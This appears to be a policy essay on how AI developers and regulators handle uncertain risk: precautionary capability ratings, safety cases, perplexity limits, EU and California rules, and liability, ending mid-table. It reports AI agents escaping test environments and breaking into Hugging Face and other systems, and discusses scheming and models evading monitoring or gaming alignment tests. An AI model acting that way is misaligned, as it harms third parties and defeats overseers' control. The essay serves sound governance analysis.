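OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, on 17 July 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

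In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model then scored 44% on a test of practical virology, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities. ChatGPT agent had comparable knowledge and could also search for papers and use software. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition of High, but rated it High as a precaution.

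Like Anthropic, OpenAI released its product anyway. Users accepted closer monitoring, and some biologists with legitimate questions risked being blocked. OpenAI paid for the monitoring and for outside testing of the safeguards. The following month, it rated GPT-5 as High capability in biology, again without definitive evidence.

The company later extended the approach to other risks. In December, Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was assuming new models could pose a high risk while strengthening them for defensive cybersecurity work. Eight months later, an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI then tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’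 Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The episode shows that the assumption was a sensible forecast of where the models were heading, but it is much weaker evidence that the models of December 2025 were themselves dangerous. No comparable event has settled the question for biology.

### How a default differs from an upper bound

Calculating an upper bound requires data and an assumption about how the data relate to the risk. A company can use a default without either, even when nobody can put a credible number on the danger, because the default determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Regulators of carcinogens use straight-line extrapolation in much the same way, although their default does produce an estimate.

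The drawback of this default is that a model is treated as dangerous until the evidence crosses some threshold and as safe afterwards, whereas a bound on risk tightens with each additional trial. If nobody has stated the threshold in advance, one executive may take "we cannot rule it out" to mean a 30% chance of danger and another may take it to mean a 1% chance.

A company's willingness to apply the default also depends on how much the required precautions cost. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a filter costing 1 unit would prevent all of it. The filter is worth using if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.1%. If the only available precaution were to cancel the product, at a cost of 200 units, the chance would have to exceed 20%.

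Suppose the developer bears only a tenth of the harm but the full cost of any precaution. It will use the filter when the chance of danger exceeds 1%, but it will never cancel the product, because its share of the harm would be only 100 units even if the model were certain to be dangerous. The two decisions of 2025 are therefore weak evidence of how either company would behave if the default required it to give up a model.

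Treating a model as dangerous also limits the risk only if the safeguards work, and a developer has to extrapolate from tests to establish that they do. In one Anthropic experiment, an early filter cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. With so many attacks, the sampling error is well under one percentage point. The extrapolation could still be wrong because of model error, since people with time and a motive might do better than the machine-written attacks.

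### Safety cases for training runs

Both decisions of 2025 were about release. By 2026 OpenAI had seen its models cause problems during training and testing, and on 28 September it published guidelines for the training stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

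The team that wants to train the model must make the argument, which has to cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how the model is contained, and how staff would notice if something went wrong. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the process in detail. Another staff member looks for holes in the case, independently assesses the risk, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, any one of whom can stop the run.

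Giving each reviewer a veto makes the decision more cautious without anyone calculating an upper bound, because the most worried reviewer's view prevails. If three reviewers' estimates of a risk vary at random, the highest will typically lie at about the 79th percentile of that variation. If each reviewer would independently stop an unsafe run half the time, only one unsafe run in eight would get past all three. However, vetoes also stop more safe runs. If each reviewer would wrongly stop a safe run 5% of the time, about 14% of safe runs would be stopped.

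But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company. If they all tend to make the same mistake, half of the unsafe runs get through, as they would with a single reviewer. The written dissent may matter more than the number of vetoes, since it is meant to give the reviewers something the training team left out.

The guidelines also make a senior leader directly accountable for each run's safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI will reportedly take this into account in performance reviews. This moves some of the burden of harm onto a person who can prevent it. Still, a poor review is a small loss compared with the harm a serious failure could do to outsiders, and a leader whose run produces a successful model will presumably be rewarded for that too.

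Some of the rules take the decision to pause training away from people who might be tempted to carry on. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is supposed to pause all the affected runs. A safety case therefore has to remain valid throughout training, not just pass one review at the start.

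Outsiders see much less than the reviewers. The board's Safety and Security Committee can read the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. OpenAI promises to tell the public the findings of investigations into serious incidents, along with any changes to its practices, but only after the investigation ends. Affected third parties should hear as soon as possible. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them within weeks.

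Written dissent works only if employees think it is safe to disagree. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni tell the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and say their dealings with outside organisations were within their jobs. This is only their side of the dispute. Their recommendations are relevant to the guidelines whoever is right about the dismissals. They want clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups, and they want OpenAI to keep chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

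In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, acknowledges that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules for managing these risks, and calls for mandatory national requirements. Lehane also promises that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard well enough. The company paused training in August, which gives the promise some credibility, but OpenAI still decides what "well enough" means.

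### A limit set by perplexity

On 30 November OpenAI proposed applying a similar burden of proof to the whole industry. The company had argued in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) that there are reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The two principles quoted there are that limits on how smart superintelligence becomes should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

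The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word fragment an average probability of one in eight (using the geometric mean), its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when prediction is better. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning.

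The proposal defines its measure more specifically than its limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that it leaves open both the first cutoff and the evidence needed to show that people can monitor a model well enough. Without a cutoff, nobody has to prove anything yet, and Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening offer, since a shared limit would remove one of the main reasons companies give for not holding back alone. OpenAI also published its own loss figures, even though they might help competitors.

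Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format, and a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The companies also measure loss with their own software, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the loss values.

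Suppose regulators think danger begins at 145 on the capability index that Anthropic uses. In Kaplan's figures, GPT-4o scored 127 with a loss of about 0.904, so the regulators forbid any model with a loss below 0.90, expecting this to leave a wide safety margin below 145.

| Model | Approximate loss | Capability index | Under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
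| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Stopped |

The margin appeared to be 18 points. Reinforcement learning used up 15.5 of those points in o1 without changing the loss, and o3 passed the danger point while complying with the limit. GPT-4.5 broke the limit while eight points below the danger point. The error was assuming that loss tracks danger, so measuring the loss more precisely would not have helped.

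Tightening the limit would not reliably fix this either. A limit strict enough to stop o3 at 0.902 would sit just below GPT-4o's loss, and it would not separate o1 from GPT-4o, although they are 15.5 points apart. The error would also grow as the limit was used, since developers who face a cap on one quantity have a reason to improve everything else.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, used open-weight models to estimate how fast capability improves when perplexity stays the same. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight reasoning frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). At that rate, a cap on perplexity would stretch a margin that normally lasts 12 months to about 23 months (16 to 34 across the interval). Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading closed models. Under a real cap, companies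 would put more effort into other ways of raising capability, so the margin would probably run out sooner.

Doubling the available time would still be worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that perplexity misses at least half the picture but supports publishing it. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural quantity to track and set limits on.

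OpenAI suggested combining perplexity with other measurements. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to measure overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If crossing a limit on any of these triggered a review, a developer could not avoid review by shifting its effort from one kind of training to another. It would also face more false alarms, as a chemical company does when regulators use the most sensitive of several species. The ability to evade monitoring is also hard to measure, because a model that has it may hide it from the test.

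### Whether anyone can make a convincing case

All these arrangements assume that a developer could, with enough work, show that a very capable model is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubts this. Greenblatt gives companies less than a 20% chance of showing that their total risk of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25% if, within about four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts. To show this, they would need security against the most capable governments and would have to rule out scheming.

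Even if all the evidence on scheming were favourable, which Greenblatt thinks unlikely, the chance of scheming might still be 3%, about 12 times the target. Monitoring and containment might make up the difference, but Greenblatt is not confident that a company could show this without severely hampering its work. A system might be 80% likely to be safe, yet no one could tell whether it actually was. A regulator using a best estimate would then approve it, while one using an upper bound on the risk would refuse, and neither would learn much from current tests.

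Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without such a case, because they would lose their place at the frontier if they paused for years, and thinks a relatively responsible company might be right to go ahead. On this view, researchers should concentrate on clear evidence of danger that could persuade others, since a test that can only contribute to a safety case is of little use if nobody changes their behaviour when a model fails it.

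Events since then count partly against this. OpenAI has paused a large run, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. But Greenblatt's argument allows for fairly short delays like these. The proposals of November and December matter more, because Greenblatt accepted that coordination could make a long pause possible but thought it unlikely, partly because companies showed so little interest in it. Two of the leading developers have now publicly expressed interest, although they have not agreed on a limit.

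Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a period of months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become far more capable. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute.

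If Cotra is right, any upper bound on this risk is either too high to permit anything or rests on assumptions that the evidence can't support. The decision then depends almost entirely on which default applies. A strict default would require developers to stop until the science improved, while a lenient one would let them continue and expose the public to a risk that nobody had measured.

Cotra asks companies and independent investigators to produce much more evidence and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. A catastrophe would harm these scientists too, but they would gain much less than company staff from faster progress, so they would probably balance speed and safety differently. Publication would also expose investigators who were too friendly to the companies they examined. People who would share the harm would then make some of the judgements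 about model error, though companies would still withhold some details as trade secrets.

A safety case could help organise that evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, reply to Greenblatt that collecting evidence about risk throughout development is what a safety case is for. They think the critics are judging safety cases by a poor imitation of the method. For example, they object to a published sketch that uses test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why the results justify that claim. They also criticise proposals to split the case by training stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

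Researchers often justify using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. That precedent provides no support if AI developers adopt the name without the methods. A developer who does this could produce the kind of paperwork exercise that the Nimrod review described.

OpenAI's guidelines meet part of this criticism. They apply before and during training, require a response to dissent and make a named leader accountable. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described safeguards for research, internal use and public release as layers of one system. But AI developers often cannot say why a change in training made a model behave better, or whether the improvement will last in situations they have not tested, whereas an aircraft engineer can usually explain why a design decision prevents a particular failure. Better development records would show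 reviewers what the developer did, but to judge whether it worked, they would still need the evidence that Cotra wants.

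## Safety margins in European and American AI rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own safety policies and could change them at will. In the European Union, most leading developers have now promised the authorities that they will apply a safety margin, although each still chooses its own. California requires developers to publish and follow a safety policy, but the policy need not include a margin.

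### From risk tiers to a decision

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which the act calls systemic risk. These companies must assess and reduce this risk, but the act gives little detail on how. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on the safety and security chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

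A company that signs the Code must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Under Commitment 4, it defines "risk tiers" for each risk. These are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and forecast when its models will reach the next tier.

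The company also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or a label such as "moderate". The company then compares the risk with its tiers, incorporating a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the company must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

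### The margin clause

The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about the danger, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code's examples include a model that becomes more capable after the assessment, testers who fail to bring out its full ability, and users who get around its safeguards.

These are all forms of model error. The Code deals with sampling error elsewhere, by suggesting large enough samples and significance tests. A company that used a 95% confidence limit as its whole margin might therefore fall short, because the limit would not cover any of the clause's examples. The list also includes the accuracy of similar past assessments, for which a developer could use a record of forecasts like OpenAI's.

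The Code does not specify the margin's size or units, or require it to be an upper bound. A company could express it in percentage points, as a multiple, as months of expected progress or as one step on a verbal scale. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what providers accept among themselves, so the companies that choose the margins also help determine which margins count as appropriate. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle. Regulators could cite it against a small margin, but it does not imply any particular number.

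The Code calls for more caution in two places when the evidence is weaker. A company can skip outside evaluation of a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, but the comparison must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information. A company that cannot find qualified outside evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty. Food regulators also divide by a larger number when studies are missing, but they have standard figures for the increase.

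### A release near the boundary

Suppose a developer sets a tier boundary at 20% success on difficult cyberattack tasks and will release a model below it with ordinary safeguards. Its new model completes 9 of 60 tasks, so the best estimate of its success rate is 15%, and the 95% upper bound is about 25%.

| Margin | Figure compared with the 20% boundary | Release with ordinary safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
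| None | 15% | Yes |
| Add 3 percentage points | 18% | Yes |
| Use the 95% upper bound | 25% | No |
| Double the score, to allow for better tools after release | 30% | No |

The Code clearly rules out only the case in the first row. Regulators could ask the developer in the second row how three points cover later improvements, weak testing and failed safeguards, and the developer would need an answer. But no rule requires more than three points. The developer in the third row may still have to add something for later improvements. In the last two rows, the developer can add the safeguards meant for the next tier or limit access, and then reassess the risk, rather than cancel the product.

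If the developer had run 240 tasks and the model had completed 36, the best estimate would still be 15%, but the upper bound would be about 19%, low enough for release. Adding three points to the best estimate gives 18% with either test, so a developer who uses that margin gains nothing by running the larger test.

A developer may have to act even if its margin is large enough today. If it expects an update next month to raise the score to 21%, the risk may foreseeably become unacceptable soon, though the Code doesn't define "soon".

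The developer chooses the boundary as well as the margin. A developer with a boundary of 20% and a margin of five percentage points stops at a score of 15%, while a rival with a boundary of 30% and a margin of ten points stops at 20%. The rival's rule is weaker even though its margin is twice as large. Regulators therefore learn little from the margin unless they also examine the reasons for the boundary.

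### What developers must prove, and to whom

By the time a model goes on sale, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report justifying why the risks are acceptable. The report must detail the safety margin and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information.

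The developer must therefore produce the evidence, but it does not have to wait for approval. The AI Office may let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. The model may already be in use when the authorities find the report unconvincing, and they then have to make a case against the model. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a company to reduce a risk after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. Doubts about a released model tend to count in the developer's favour, as they do for industrial chemicals registered under REACH.

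Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the act and show by other means that it does, but it has not promised to use a margin. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes compliance with the Code as giving a presumption of conformity with the act. That presumption can't be absolute, because under the Code's stated objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

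The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. When a journalist asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no public sign that the Commission has fined a developer under these powers or ordered a recall.

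The authorities also depend heavily on what companies tell them. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. With 36 staff, there are about two to seven people per company to judge arguments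 that the company's specialists may have spent months preparing.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. But the law does not set an acceptable level of risk or require a developer to hold back a model that exceeds one.

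If the developer in the cyberattack example had promised to use a 95% upper bound, releasing the model with ordinary safeguards would probably violate its framework. If it had promised only to consider uncertainty "as appropriate", the state would struggle to prove a violation. The law therefore gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the fine can reach $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The largest EU fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million.

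Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of SB 53's purpose in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment review. They argue that policymakers risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait, and that SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later rules. Because companies have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, and government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

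According to the review, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. That decision largely determines whether the law can produce useful evidence about margins. Unlike a promise to be careful, a published margin can be compared with what happens after release, even if it turns out to be too small.

### What the published frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process each count for a quarter of the total. One researcher scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. A promise that a company "may" do something earned less than a promise that it "will".

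Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54% overall. It would have reached only 39% for risk analysis, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, so companies have few good examples to copy from one another in that area.

Four of the criteria bear directly on margins and uncertainty:

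| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies scoring 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to think testers bring out as much ability as an attacker could | 90% | 5 of 12 |
| An allowance for improvements made after training | 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Reasons, with a stated confidence level, why the safeguards keep risk acceptable | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| Acceptable risk expressed as probability times severity | 0% | 12 of 12 |

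The companies did best on the first criterion, which is meant to ensure that a test gives an upper bound on what the model can do. They did worst at stating how much risk they would accept. Unless someone has said how much risk is too much, an upper bound on capability isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

Some frameworks also became less specific. Google DeepMind's framework had given doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI substantially accelerating AI research, but a later version referred only to "historical rates". In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Stelling and colleagues accept that such changes can reflect learning, but without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell learning from backsliding.

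The scores measure what companies promised in writing, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, and one that stated a poorly chosen margin could score well. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI scored. But under a law like SB 53, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has published, so the low scores matter even if actual practice is better.

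### Government tests before release

In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for stronger rules than the EU's or California's. Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside companies' own tests and independent assessments. Governments would set safety and robustness standards, and test results would inform decisions about what may go ahead and with which safeguards.

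In the cyberattack example, the developer would then have to wait for the government's results. If the government also had to approve the release, an inconclusive test could keep the model off the market, and the developer would bear the burden of the delay. But a law can require a test without requiring the model to pass it. Officials would then know more about the risk, but a developer could still release a model whose upper bound was too high.

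Government testers would also have to extrapolate from small tests, so they would still need a margin. They would have one less reason to make it small, because they would not earn revenue from a release, though regulators can also be too cautious. Microsoft's proposal deserves a close look because the company sells AI products, and a large company can withstand the delay more easily than a small one. But the proposal would also apply to any leading model that Microsoft built.

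### Who should set the margin

The best argument for letting developers choose their own margins is that they know the most, since they see unreleased models, internal test results and plans for the next version. Any number regulators set today could soon be out of date. Anthropic dropped its sixfold compute buffer because it could not support the figure, and an outside regulator would have had even less evidence for one. Different dangers may also need different margins, because a developer can correct some mistakes after release but can't recall stolen model weights.

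A developer that bears only part of the harm has a reason to choose a less cautious estimate than the public would want. Under the Code, it could describe that choice as appropriate without misrepresenting any data.

Critics also object that the margins share no common scale. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that AI developers usually define acceptable risk by capability thresholds, whereas other industries use the likelihood and severity of harm. Many developers also count only the risk their model adds to some baseline, and they choose different baselines. The paper warns that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. For example, if every developer follows a rule that allows each new model to be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the permitted risk more than doubles after 15 releases.

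Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them design the tests and estimate the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how cautious the estimate should be, because that depends on how bad the harm would be for other people. Regulators could set the level of caution without writing the tests. For instance, they could tell developers to compare a 95% upper bound with the tier boundary and add a stated allowance for later improvements, unless the developers had evidence for a different margin. The developer that ran 60 cyberattack tasks would then have to run more or add safeguards.

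Any such default would be partly arbitrary, as the hundredfold factor for food chemicals is, and the confidence limit would still omit most model error. Developers might also raise their tier boundaries in response, so regulators would have to review those too. But outsiders could compare developers, and a developer that wanted a smaller margin would have to produce evidence for it. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with guidance from the AI Office in between, so the EU might be able to add a default without passing a new law.

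## Liability when a safety argument proves wrong

If a safety case satisfies every reviewer but proves wrong and somebody is hurt, liability law determines whether the developer or the victim bears the loss. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that condition, although product liability law usually still requires the victim to show that the product was defective.

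### What each rule encourages

American courts often judge reasonable care with a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Following common practice isn't a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was found at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, though most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

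Imagine an AI product that could cause one accident costing outsiders $100 million. Its developer has three options (costs in millions of dollars):

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Standard | 2 | 4% | 4 | 6 |
| Extensive | 5 | 2% | 2 | 7 |

Hand's test requires the standard precautions, which cost $2 million and prevent $6 million of expected harm. It does not require the extensive ones, which cost another $3 million and prevent only $2 million more. A developer that can pay for the accident will choose standard precautions under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it pays the $2 million for precautions and the victims bear the remaining $4 million of expected harm, while under strict liability the developer bears both, a total of $6 million.

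Under negligence, victims bear the cost of honest extrapolation errors. If the safety case was wrong in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the chance of an accident with standard precautions might really be 8%. The developer's cost under negligence then stays at $2 million, while the victims' expected loss doubles to $8 million. Under strict liability, the developer still compensates the victims, so its expected cost rises to $10 million.

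Strict liability works less well if the developer can't pay for the harm. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If our developer has only $25 million, that is the most an accident can cost it. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $2.5 million if it takes no precautions (10% of $25 million) and $3 million if it takes standard ones ($2 million for the precautions plus 4% of $25 million), so it takes none. Under negligence, standard precautions cost $2 million and remove its liability, so it takes them.

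| Developer's assets | Precautions under strict liability | Precautions under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | None | None |
| $25 million | None | Standard |
| $50 million | Standard | Standard |

In this example, negligence works for developers with more than $20 million, and strict liability works only for those with more than $33 million. The example leaves out reputation and the fact that precautions use up some of the developer's money. It also assumes that courts can tell what care was reasonable, which is optimistic for frontier AI. The largest AI companies could pay for a $100 million accident, but none could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

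### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, mainly because AI agents it was testing had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It describes similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases that held health information, and a continuing danger to any computer connected to the internet. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

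The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Headwaters Wire's summary of the complaint, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), also includes the allegation that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework.

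California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, not for negligence. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights, and what a defendant knew can still matter. When a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance in 2017, it required proof that they had known lead paint was dangerous when they promoted it for use in homes. In a similar case, a company's own risk estimates could be valuable evidence for the state.

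Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, remove the alleged nuisance and give up profits from the conduct. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counts as one violation, or about $88 million if each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the complaint counts in the July attack does.

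The suit does not seek damages for Hugging Face, which would have to sue separately to recover its losses. The state is more concerned with costs to the public. It says in its complaint that people and organisations should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) opens with the same point. The example above left out this cost, which outsiders bear even without an accident.

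An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first argument could help either side. If no laboratory knows how to prevent such incidents, it is harder to say which reasonable precaution OpenAI failed to take, though the state can point to the missing monitoring. But if every laboratory knows about the problem, OpenAI cannot easily call the harm unforeseeable.

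On 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta had defended the suit in a newsletter, accusing OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. The case is at its earliest stage, with no ruling reported by early December, and the state has yet to prove its allegations.

### Whether a written upper bound helps the defendant

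A developer that calculates an upper bound on its product's risk creates a document that either side may later use in court.

The defence can use the safety case to show care. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security, including interviews with judges, attorneys and insurers, which found that documenting good governance can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. A developer that acts on an upper bound may also do more than negligence law requires, since Hand's test uses expected harm. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, as the first section assumed, then after 1,000 clean trials the expected number of failures is about 1,000 per million uses and the upper bound is 2,990. If each failure costs $1,000, the expected harm over a million uses is about $1 million, so Hand's test does not require a $2 million precaution that would prevent every failure.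 A developer that relied on the upper bound would put the harm at $2.99 million and take the precaution, and could show a jury its reasons.

The victims' lawyers can use the same document to tell the jury that the company knew there might be 2,990 failures and released the product anyway. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, shows how this might work. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. Florida claims negligence and strict liability, among other things, and seeks damages and penalties (PPC Land, 2026).

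Jurors may punish a company just for weighing the risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors versions of an accident case and found that they tended to award higher punitive damages if the company had compared the cost of a safety measure with the value of the lives it would save. Jurors did not treat companies better for placing a higher value on life. The cases were hypothetical, and comparing lives with money is more provocative than stating a confidence limit.

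A developer's precautions probably matter more than the upper bound on failures it writes down. If its safety case gives a bound of 2,990 failures, that document supports the defence when the developer designed its safeguards and monitoring for that many, but helps the victims when it designed them for zero because none occurred in testing. Calculating an upper bound is therefore risky for a developer that does not intend to act on it.

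A negligence rule can also discourage a developer from finding out how risky its product is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the product in the earlier example is a riskier kind, with an 8% chance of an accident under standard precautions. Extensive precautions would still reduce that to 2%. A test costing $0.3 million would reveal which kind it is.

| | Developer's cost under negligence | Total cost to everyone |
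|---|---|---|
| Skip the test and take standard precautions | $2.0 million | $6.8 million |
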